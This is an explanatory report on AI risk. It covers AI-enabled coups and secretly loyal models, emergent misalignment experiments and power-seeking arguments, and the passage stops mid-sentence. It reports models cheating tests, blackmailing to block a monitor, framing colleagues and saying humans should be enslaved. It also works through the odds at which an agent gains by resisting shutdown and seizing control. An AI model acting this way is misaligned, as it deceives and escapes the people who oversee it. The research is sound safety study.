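Even if Reeves succeeded, a coup in one country would not be a catastrophe for humanity, however terrible for the people there. Power is still widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, according to *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

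Davidson replies in a forum post about the report, *AI-enabled coups*, that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in superhuman AI. In the interview, he said that while power in the United States remains divided, American companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps the price down, and many influential groups don't want to dominate the country's allies. But a dictator could make the companies charge extortionate prices and run foreign policy for his own benefit. This is a good reason to think that a coup would make the leading country more dangerous. It doesn't establish that the country would take over the world, because China and Russia would still have nuclear weapons, and a narrow lead in AI would not enable it to disarm them.

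Rivals at home might also resist, since they would have powerful AI of their own. Davidson's view of whether this would work depends on the kind of coup. If a few people have exclusive access to the best systems, their opponents are outmatched. If the army's robots openly obey the president, even excellent AI would hardly help rivals, because no company can install its own software on hardware the government controls. Rivals are much more useful against a secret loyalty. Someone who has corrupted one laboratory's model has probably not corrupted all the others, so rival laboratories can use their own models to check it.

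The Project Prometheus scenario has no such rivals, and critics can fairly say that it assumes a very large lead. Forethought maintains that a single dominant project would raise the risk but isn't necessary for it. Its researchers also give reasons to expect a lead. Training costs are rising beyond what most companies can afford, the first laboratory to automate AI research might quickly outrun the rest, and a government might merge the laboratories for security. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others. These are forecasts, and an executive's plot would fail if they were wrong, because he has to deceive every auditor and competitor. The presidential route seems more plausible, at least in a country where the president is already strong, because a president whose robots openly obey him doesn't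 have to deceive anybody.

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He had in mind perhaps two uncertain steps, each with a 40 per cent chance of happening, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan working technically. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come through either a company or a president.

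### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought wants developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, and to write rules against such help into their government contracts and the documents that describe how the models should behave. Reeves's adviser would then have refused to help him. But many of the steps in seizing power look innocent on their own. Lobbying is legal, and an engineer has to find a security hole before she can fix it, so a model that sees one conversation at a time may not notice anything wrong. Companies would therefore have to log requests and review them over longer periods.

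The people with the most to gain from AI loyal to them may also be in charge of the rules against it, and 80,000 Hours warns that they might remove those rules. Forethought replies that many usurpers would be opportunists who act only when they have an easy chance, and that removing a safeguard is hard to justify when it imposes little burden. This is reasonable, but it gives little reason to think that safeguards would stop a determined head of state.

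Audits could look for hidden loyalties directly. They work best when auditors can inspect the model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it, but executives decide who gets that access, and an auditor with weaker AI than the company's may still miss a hidden loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests that secret loyalties may be easier to find than harmful goals that arise by accident. It lists only about 25 high-priority suspects, mainly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and auditors can test for loyalty to each of them by name. An attacker also has to tell his AI researchers what he wants in something close to plain language, and other people can read those messages. Davidson also suggests that companies store copies of their models securely, so that better tests might expose a loyalty years later.

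The risk of exposure deters insiders more than states. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider who tampers with a model, but only damage to diplomatic relations and potential sanctions for a state.

Wider access would prevent anyone from monopolizing the best advice. Forethought would make strategic capabilities public where possible, and otherwise share them with company boards, employees, auditors and legislators from every major party. It doesn't recommend this for hacking or weapons design, because each additional user increases the danger of an attack or a leak. It proposes instead that several government bodies supervise weapons design, which protects the public only as long as those bodies remain independent of one another.

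If an army bought its AI from several suppliers, a corrupted system from one would face uncorrupted systems from the others. Davidson imagines a robot that one company's model steers and another company's model can shut down. The arrangement fails if one company is far ahead, or if all the suppliers used the same laboratory's AI to design their products. It also offers no protection against a president whom every supplier's robots openly obey.

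AI that obeys the law rather than a person would fill that gap. A law-following robot would refuse an illegal order to arrest legislators, as a good soldier should. However, someone has to decide what the law means when the president and the courts disagree. If the AI deferred to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. Forethought thinks it more promising for AI to predict what such a committee would decide in good faith, although that standard is much vaguer. Some steps towards a coup may also not be illegal, and Forethought gives the example of inserting a secret loyalty into an AI.

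Breaking the law can also be justified. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and asked whether an army that always enforced the law would make such breaks impossible. Davidson conceded that it might lock in too much. A country that automates its army has to decide in advance which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis, whereas human soldiers have been able to wait until the crisis comes. Obedience to the law still looks like the best of these safeguards in a working democracy, because it is the only one aimed directly at open loyalty, but under a dictator who writes the laws it would mean obeying the dictator.

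### When permanent rule by a few would be existential

An AI-enabled coup would count as existential only if the new rulers controlled the whole world, or enough of it that no free society could resist them, and could never be removed.

Tyrannies have ended when the tyrant died, when his generals turned on him, when foreign armies beat him, or when the subjects whose work he needed stopped cooperating. A ruler with a completely loyal AI workforce would not need human generals or workers, and a ruler of the world would have no foreign armies to fear. Forethought adds that he could replace even the allies who helped him take power, and that AI systems might keep pursuing his goals far into the future, so his death need not end the regime. No one has evidence of how faithfully AI systems would carry out his wishes over centuries. He might also be wrong about their loyalty, and so make it easier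 for systems with their own goals to take control.

A dictatorship confined to one country would not meet this standard, even if it lasted indefinitely, because only that country's people would lose their future. Davidson thinks the ruler of a weaker country might stay in power permanently by making a deal with a great power.

People disagree about how bad permanent rule over the whole world by a small group would be. Davidson has argued that it might be worse than a takeover by AI. But a reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that if human rule destroyed a tenth of the future's value and AI rule destroyed nearly all of it, a human takeover might be worth having as protection against an AI takeover. Much depends on whether the ruler would let people live well, but under any ruler, people could never again choose how to be governed.

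## Whether training an AI to do harm makes it hostile to people in general

A ruler who uses AI against other people needs it to harm only the people he chooses, but training a model to hurt some people may also make it hostile to others. Premise 2 could then come true even if nobody involved wanted it to. Since early 2025, researchers have produced an effect of this kind in language models, which is the most direct experimental support for this part of the claim. But the effect depends heavily on what the training examples imply about the assistant, and it appears more in what models write than in what they do.

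### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known experiment used insecure computer code rather than anything related to weapons. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary programming help, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw. The user never mentioned security, and the assistant did not disclose the flaw. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as the researchers expected.

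The researchers did not expect the model to give harmful answers when they asked it about other things. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested searching the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make her woozy. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AIs are inherently superior and that "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

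Betley and colleagues asked each model eight open-ended questions of this sort many times. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored every answer for harmfulness, and the researchers used another score to exclude answers that made no sense. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers about 20 per cent of the time, up from 0 per cent before fine-tuning. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

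These rates depend on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that GPT-4o's rate was only 6 per cent on a longer list of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 20 per cent figure therefore describes the model's answers to open-ended questions, and an ordinary user would probably have seen a lower rate.

Models can also become misaligned after fine-tuning on data other than insecure code. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, and it produced many numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting dataset of nearly 15,000 lists. GPT-4o began to give misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the lists. Other researchers got misaligned answers up to 40 per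 cent of the time by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless advice about extreme sports. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained before the researchers fine-tuned it, so safety training isn't the cause.

### What happened when the user asked for the flaws

Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find out which part of the training mattered. In one, they kept the programming requests but replaced the flawed code with secure code. The model stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code is harmless by itself.

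In another, they kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for code with security holes, for example to teach a class about them. The model learned to write the same flaws but did not develop similar hostility. This is the most informative of the three comparisons because the assistant wrote the same code and only the reason for writing it differed.

The remaining comparison used models that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. These models helped with whatever anyone asked but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave harmful advice to people who had not asked for anything harmful.

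A company that suppresses a military model's refusals so that it will answer soldiers' questions, as discussed earlier, is doing something close to this last comparison. Suppressing refusals makes the model useful to more people with bad intentions, but the experiment gives little reason to expect the model to turn against people on its own.

Later work suggests that training on openly requested flaws can also cause misalignment under some conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they surrounded each question with wording like that in the training examples, with a remark about preparing class materials and a note that the purpose was legitimate, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent. One model answered a question about gender roles by saying that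 women belong in the kitchen. With the same wording, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code, and was 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o trained on the openly requested flaws.

Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast in a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on the hidden flaws, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after training on the openly requested ones. The whole effect is weak in a model that small, so this result is less informative than those from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A legitimate reason for harmful work seems to greatly reduce the spread of misalignment in large models without always removing it.

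### Intent and character

Betley and colleagues propose that whether such training makes an assistant hostile in general depends on the assistant's apparent intent. Secretly adding a security hole to a trusting user's code looks malicious, while writing the same hole for a teacher who asked for it does not.

Many researchers explain this by supposing that training selects a character for the model. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate all sorts of people, from careful doctors to swindlers and fictional villains. Later training settles it into the role of a helpful assistant, and each new example is evidence about that assistant's character. Most people who would sabotage a stranger's code would also lie to him and give him cruel advice, so training that makes the model more like them changes its answers on every subject. This can happen without the model drawing any conclusion about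 itself, because training only has to strengthen whatever internal pattern best fits the examples.

There is some evidence for such patterns. Betley and colleagues cite work that identified a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Nadaf looked for something similar before any harmful training. He gave the model the same reply twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the replies were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity had to come from how the speaker was described. The differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects.

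Nadaf then blocked this shared pattern throughout harmful fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that one internal pattern can spread hostility from one subject to others, at least in the one model Nadaf studied. The fall to zero is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow task.

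A rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that training changes whatever parts of the network help with the task, and some of those parts also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. One of Nadaf's measurements suggests that this may be partly right. The first adjustment a model made when learning from insecure code pushed it slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first adjustment from the same code with an educational purpose, as the intent hypothesis predicts. But the first adjustment from harmless conversation pushed it further than either, so something other than intent had a larger effect.

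### Training for surveillance and war

An army's model would learn from examples very unlike the ones in these experiments, and it isn't obvious what character the model would pick up from them. *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI written during the February 2026 contract dispute, suggested that forcing Anthropic to train an amoral Claude for military use could give Claude a toxic personality and make it misbehave unpredictably.

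The character account supports this worry. A person who will carry out any order, including an order to kill, is usually someone who doesn't care much about other people. If a model learns from thousands of examples in which the assistant tracks a dissident or chooses whom to shoot and never objects, the training might select a character without a conscience, even though the generals wanted only obedience. The model might not even obey them, since a character with no regard for foreign civilians has no particular reason to respect its own officers.

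In March 2026 a few researchers who shared this worry posted a small test of it online. They trained versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, on three sets of 3,000 questions with bad answers. Two sets showed disregard for personal privacy, one mildly and the other strongly. The third encouraged acting alone and rashly when the risks and benefits were unclear. They then asked each model questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it made sense, was harmful and did not simply return to the subject of the training.

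After training on the strong privacy set, 11.25 per cent of answers met that test. The figure was 0.25 per cent after the mild set, the same as for the original model, and zero after the set on rash autonomous action. The researchers took the result as a sign that training models for mass surveillance could lead to emergent misalignment.

That conclusion goes further than the data. The examples included advising users against inconveniences such as two-factor authentication, the second check that protects an online account. Such advice harms the user, much as the assistant's answers did in the insecure-code examples. An intelligence agency would more likely train its model on its own analysts' requests to track other people, and in those examples the model would not deceive the people it worked for. The result may therefore have more to do with bad advice than with surveillance.

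The same researchers had also warned about autonomous weapons, but their data do not support that warning at all. The model that learned rash autonomous action gave no misaligned answers, which surprised them a little. They used no examples involving weapons, because they took Anthropic's objection to be about machines acting alone rather than about weapons as such. The test therefore can't show that training a model to select targets would be safe, but it gives no reason to think that such training would make the model misaligned in other areas.

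Defenders of military AI can reasonably reply to the argument about obedience that lawful orders a commander states openly closely resemble the user's requests for insecure code to teach a class. In both cases, someone with an acceptable purpose asks for something dangerous, and the assistant provides it. Pretraining data also contain many descriptions of soldiers who kill in battle and treat prisoners decently, so training on military examples might give the model the character of a conscientious officer. The models that learned only to stop refusing also support this reply. The reply seems stronger than the argument about obedience for a model that answers soldiers' questions or identifies tanks in photographs.

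The reply gets weaker as the orders get worse. Models learn from what the training examples imply, regardless of whether the actions are legal, so a lawful surveillance request can look like stalking if the example leaves out the warrant. Earlier safety training may also matter. According to Betley and colleagues, other researchers found that narrow harmful training caused more misalignment in models without safety training than in models that had it. An army that removed a model's refusals before training it on harmful examples might therefore cause broader misalignment than one that left them in place.

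The models that produced the 7.1 per cent result looked harmless until a request resembled their training. A military model's daily work would resemble its training, so general safety tests could miss hostility that appeared in operations. The extent of the danger is unknown because none of these experiments trained a large model on openly stated orders to kill.

### Models that learn to cheat

Developers can also cause the effect without giving a model examples of harm. They often train models on tasks that a program scores, and a model may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model that earns a reward when its code passes tests may write code that shuts down before the tests can run.

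In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's own programming exercises went on to reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to reproduce this result in *Shallow Beliefs*, a study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described some ways of cheating in its instructions. In the runs where the model discovered cheating, it ended up cheating almost every time.

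The researchers then put the models into invented situations. In one, a company was about to commission a monitoring system that could detect misaligned AI, and the model had information it could use as blackmail to stop this. In another, the model was a trading assistant that would gain influence if one more human manager got into trouble with the regulator, and it could fabricate the evidence. An automated auditor also held long conversations with the models, looking for deception and willingness to help with abuse. Across these tests, the models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than the ones that hadn't.

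This is more relevant to well-meaning companies than the insecure-code experiments are, because a company may reward cheating by mistake but has to choose to train a model on sabotaged code.

Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results, however. Researchers working for the British government trained several open models to cheat, and they learned to do so quite reliably. The models' average rates of misalignment stayed below 15 per cent and varied a lot from run to run, but one small model framed its colleague in up to 71 per cent of trials.

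Another group trained two larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, on a more varied set of exercises and let them discover the cheats for themselves. Both came to cheat habitually, and the OpenAI model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. It also learned to replace a basic system program so that every test appeared to pass. Yet the researchers found essentially no misalignment on questions about the models' character or in situations with no score to earn. Fine-tuning on harmful examples, by contrast, did make both models misaligned. The researchers' best guess is that the cheating exercises taught the models a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to seek reward or a broadly misaligned character.

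Experiments that find no dramatic effect are also less likely to be published, so the published results probably overstate how reliably cheating spreads to other harmful behavior.

### Giving the model permission

If the assistant's apparent intent causes the hostility, developers might prevent it by changing what the training implies about that intent. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction that permits or requests the bad behaviour during training, then remove it afterwards. Jose and Stastny told Llama that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Llama still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on their misalignment tests as models that had never cheated.

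This is some of the best evidence for the intent hypothesis, because the models learned the same behaviour and only its meaning changed. It also suggests an easy precaution for armies, which is for a defence ministry to state in every training example who is giving the order, under what authority and why. Jose and Stastny note that Anthropic already includes inoculation prompting in the constitution it uses to train Claude, but that the British researchers measured no benefit from it.

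Inoculation can hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". With no instruction, these models behaved much better than models trained without the inoculation. But a harmless instruction, such as to be truth-seeking, brought the misaligned answers back. It had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

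In another experiment, they used a set of training answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. When asked their name with a formatting cue from the training, models trained on these answers alone called themselves Hitler in 31 per cent of replies. Inoculating the models during training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying almost stopped this in most runs. Repeating the instruction after training made them call themselves Hitler again nearly every time, and in some runs so did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The models had apparently linked the character to the instruction's wording, largely regardless of its meaning.

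Companies may do better than this in practice. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misalignment when a model learned from answers it had written itself, which is closer to how companies use reinforcement learning. In one comparison, when the inoculation line was repeated, a model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent for one trained on another model's answers. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers to harmless variants of the line.

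Two simpler remedies have similar weaknesses. One is to mix the harmful examples with good ones. Earlier work had suggested that a model became misaligned only if at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found signs of misalignment at 5 per cent when they asked for answers in the form of computer code. At 20 per cent, GPT-4o seemed almost perfectly well behaved in ordinary conversation but gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time in that format. The other remedy, giving the model good training afterwards, worked much better. After 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate of misaligned answers in the code format was only 0.41 per cent.

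Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 artificial articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults, and trained Llama on them before it learned to cheat. The model came to describe cheating favourably, and kept doing so when they argued with it. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. A second set of documents, which linked cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning, influenced the model as intended. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, although they tested only one model.

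A military doctrine might fail in the same way. A defence ministry could teach its model that killing under orders is honourable, and the model could repeat this in every interview, but training it to kill could still have made it hostile.

### Newer models

The strongest results come from two old models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of thirteen harmful training sets on eight models with public weights. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including anti-human sentiment, and expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible for that model. A model that went from 10 per cent anti-human answers to 40 per cent would score 0.33.

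The models' average scores for anti-human sentiment varied widely. Ministral-3-14B, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.46, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.35. Of the two most recent models, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.07, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did not change at all. Control models that learned good answers to the same training questions barely changed, so the harmful content caused the increases.

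Training on insecure code, the material that started this line of research, had little effect. Across the eight models, the rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00, though discrimination increased. Some other datasets, such as incorrect financial advice, still led to misaligned answers to those questions.

It is too early to conclude that developers have solved the problem. Qwen3.8 might have been unaffected because it has an unusual design and the fine-tuning method left an important part of most of its layers unchanged. Gemma 4 became noticeably more deceptive even though its other scores hardly changed. On the other hand, Ministral lost some of its general ability during fine-tuning, which may partly explain its high scores. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set, and results can differ between runs.

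For this claim, how misalignment changes as models advance matters more than any one score. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in more capable models, which would make the danger grow as AI improves. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size, and the newest models were the least affected. None of these studies fine-tuned the leading closed models of 2026, which a major government would most want to adapt.

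### Hostile statements and hostile plans

Writing that AI should enslave humanity is different from acting to enslave anyone. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and they caution that their tests may not predict practical harm. The same model might recommend a hitman in one conversation and invite Nazis to an imaginary dinner party in the next. Both answers are malicious, but they serve no common goal. To act against humanity, a system would have to keep one aim through a long series of steps and hide it from people who could switch it off, which would be harder if it told strangers that humans deserve slavery.

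Hostility that appears only in certain contexts is harder for developers to notice. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison only when they also contained fish. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. A system whose hostility depends on the topic in this way could hurt somebody badly, but it couldn't pursue a long campaign.

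The reward-hacking experiments come closer to showing plans. Unlike voicing an opinion, blackmailing an executive or framing a colleague takes several steps towards a specific goal. However, the researchers invented the situations and supplied both the motive and the opportunity. The goals were also small, such as avoiding a monitor or trading more money, and did not require harming people in general.

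A model that controls weapons could kill somebody with a single hostile decision, even if it had no plan. If it made such a decision once in every thousand opportunities, it would make about a hundred in 100,000. An army that installed the same model in all its drones might see many fail in similar circumstances. Civilians and the army's own soldiers could die in large numbers before anyone understood why. This is a strong reason not to let a model with a doubtful character fire weapons. A sustained attack on humanity would also require a lasting goal, and nothing in these experiments suggests that training a model to do narrow harm gives it one.

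## Whether a system could judge people expendable without being trained to harm

In the best-known argument for loss of control, a capable AI system with a lasting goal that is harmless in itself, such as proving theorems, might kill or subjugate people because they were in its way.

### Hatred, indifference and moral judgement

A system might treat people as expendable because it hated them and hurting them was part of its aim. Films usually show this kind of system, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o sounded like one when it recommended enslaving humans.

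A system might also be indifferent to people. A farmer who ploughs a field has nothing against the mice in it, but he doesn't plan around them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger, as saying that an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something ...".

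A system might also care about right and wrong and conclude that something better should replace humanity. Some philosophers already hold views that could support this conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions two arguments that a future without people would not be a catastrophe: our descendants might suffer, or our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

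An indifferent system would leave people alone if sparing them did not hinder its goals, and it would trade with them if trade helped it. A system that hated people might keep some of them alive to suffer. A system with a moral case for replacing people might refuse any bargain, though people could argue with it. Most of the literature concerns indifference, because it is the easiest of the three to explain.

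### From a harmless goal to a conflict with people

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only aim was to play good chess. He reasoned that, without special precautions, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since it can't play chess when it is off, and would take resources that helped it play better. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual form. It has five steps:

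1. A capable AI system has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. Intelligence doesn't determine the goal, so the goal could be almost anything, including something that leaves people out.
3. A few means help with almost any goal. They include staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, reasoning better, developing technology and acquiring resources.
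4. The system will therefore probably pursue those means, whatever its goal is.
5. People control resources and can switch the system off or retrain it, so it comes into conflict with them. If it is capable enough, it wins.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, illustrates the third step with a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs.

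Some of the means on the list are more doubtful than others. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an agent might choose to change its goals so that it always honoured contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing effective means, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It's also less clear that an AI would try to improve itself. Bales and his co-authors cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI might hold back because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, which is the same worry people have about building the AI. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are harder to dispute, and they are also the most likely to bring a system into conflict with people.

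*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an early mathematical model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of how an agent's indifference could lead to harm. The model divides the universe into regions. At each moment, an agent distributes its resources among them to maximise the total value, by its own standards, of what happens in all of them. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to do so if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. Anybody living in a drained region would lose whatever they depended on. Thorstad objects that such models leave out moral understanding and motivation from the start, so they can't show that a real system would lack them.

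### Goals that nobody chose

A developer is unlikely to build a system that is indifferent to people on purpose, so the argument needs an account of how one could arise by accident. Bales and his co-authors point to reward hacking and to the kind of failure that sent the coin-collecting agent to the wrong place. In a boat-racing game, one system learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Another learned to collect shields for protection from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

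In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and the result was people who enjoy sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI's eventual goals would be just as hard to predict from its training, and that hardly any of the possible goals would be best served by a world full of healthy, free people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) summarises why they expect this to lead to human extinction. The system acquires power because power is useful for almost any goal. Its own goal is unlikely to match human goals exactly, so it then has both a motive and the ability to remove people as obstacles.

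This reasoning has a gap, because a goal that people don't serve well may still leave room for them. A system with vast resources could spare the Earth by giving up only a small share of them, and even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. The argument therefore works best for a system with a single goal that it always tries to advance further. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that biological minds are not like this, since people routinely pursue several conflicting aims depending on the situation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in other states.

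Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a slight preference might not be for human welfare as we understand it. A system that liked receiving human approval, for instance, might prefer something that produced approval with fewer resources than people need.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some extent. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but not dangerous. He thinks that no known example of a misdirected goal is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe, and that many of the examples come from very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better than those systems do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gave every living person tumours because experimenting on them was the fastest way to cure cancer. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o that goal and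 suggested that method, it refused and explained why the method was wrong.

This is a good answer to stories in which a machine misunderstands a wish, but a weaker one to the fear that a system will understand perfectly well what people want and pursue something else. Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere that one can know what is right without being moved by it. A model's answer to a philosopher is also poor evidence of what it would do with real power. Tests are needed to find out whether present models act on what they say.

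### A worked example

Even an indifferent agent has to weigh what it could gain from a conflict against what it could lose. In an example with invented numbers, an agent will reach its goal with probability 0.8 if people keep the power to stop it. If it tries to remove that power, it succeeds with probability *s* and then reaches its goal for certain. If it fails, it has no chance of reaching its goal.

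Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. If the agent has an 80 per cent chance of reaching its goal with people in control, leaving them in control is worth 0.8. Trying to take control is worth *s*, the chance that the attempt succeeds, so the agent gains by trying only if *s* exceeds 0.8. The same threshold applies whether it wants to cure cancer or make paperclips, and this is what is right about the idea of instrumental convergence. But an agent with a 70 per cent chance of succeeding would do better to leave people in charge, however little it cared about them.

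The threshold falls when the agent has less to lose. If its developers decide to replace it and its chance of reaching its goal under their control drops to 0.1, it gains by trying whenever *s* exceeds 0.1.

A short-term goal raises the threshold. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. People have little time to interfere, so its chance of success might be 0.99, and it would need an even better chance of winning a fight. Seizing power would also delay the delivery. A long-term goal lowers the threshold. Suppose the agent needs thirty uninterrupted years and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that people will shut it down. Its chance of lasting thirty years is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, so it would gain by trying to seize power if *s* exceeded 0.21.

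An agent might also value accepting correction. Suppose that leaving people able to correct it is worth an extra 0.1 to the agent, and that it loses this value by trying to take control, whether or not it succeeds. Then *s* must exceed 0.9. If accepting correction is worth 0.2 or more, the agent gains nothing by trying, even if it is certain to succeed. However, this protection weakens as the goal becomes more valuable. If the goal were worth 10 instead of 1 and correction were still worth 0.2, leaving people in control would be worth 8.2 and trying would be worth 10*s*, so the threshold would fall to 0.82. Thorstad calls an agent "rapidly swamping" if it could value achieving some goal strongly enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

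Finally, the agent might need people to repair its computers and run the power stations. If victory left it with only a 0.9 chance of reaching its goal, trying would be worth 0.9*s*, so it would gain by trying only if *s* exceeded about 0.89. If that chance were 0.8 or less, it would never gain by trying. This protection would disappear once robots could do the maintenance. Even before then, it would not protect people's freedom, because an agent that needed workers might take control and force them to keep working instead of killing them all.

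In the example, promoting a goal means raising the probability of reaching it. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument depends on what promoting a goal means, and philosophers have proposed more than one account. A larger assumption is that the agent calculates this way at all.

### What the theorems about power-seeking prove

In the example, the result depends on the numbers. Several researchers have tried to show mathematically that we could expect agents to generally seek power even if we knew almost nothing about their goals.

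Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent with random desires. How much the agent wants each possible outcome is represented by a number, drawn at random with no bias towards any outcome. Gallow proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, an agent that could either keep calculating the digits of pi or stop to turn people into raw materials would be no more likely to prefer the second option.

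He does find three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In many decisions it is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. Suppose it will have to choose between two prizes, and changing its desires would make it choose the first. If it keeps its desires, it can take whichever prize it now prefers, so changing them usually gains it nothing. It also tends to favour actions that leave it more choices later. If someone offers it five prizes one after another, and the game ends when it accepts one, the first prize will be its favourite only about one time in five, so it will usually wait.

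Gallow argues that these biases give at most weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default. A bias towards having more choices later may not favour staying alive. If surviving a round of Russian roulette led to further choices while refusing to play ended the game, the bias could favour pulling the trigger. People might also create choices for the agent that would disappear if it killed them. And because a random agent has so many possible actions, one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely.

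An agent can have no bias between any two plans and still be likely to start by acquiring money, so Gallow's result about pairs of actions proves less than it may seem to. Suppose the agent is equally likely to prefer any of ten plans, and nine of them begin by acquiring money. It will then start by acquiring money nine times out of ten. The bias towards keeping choices open that Gallow describes works this way for an agent that can commit to a plan. It is unclear how many plans in the real world begin by taking power from people.

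The best-known theorem about power, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, starts from a similar idea. They consider an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. Its power in a state *s* (here a label for a state, not a probability) is

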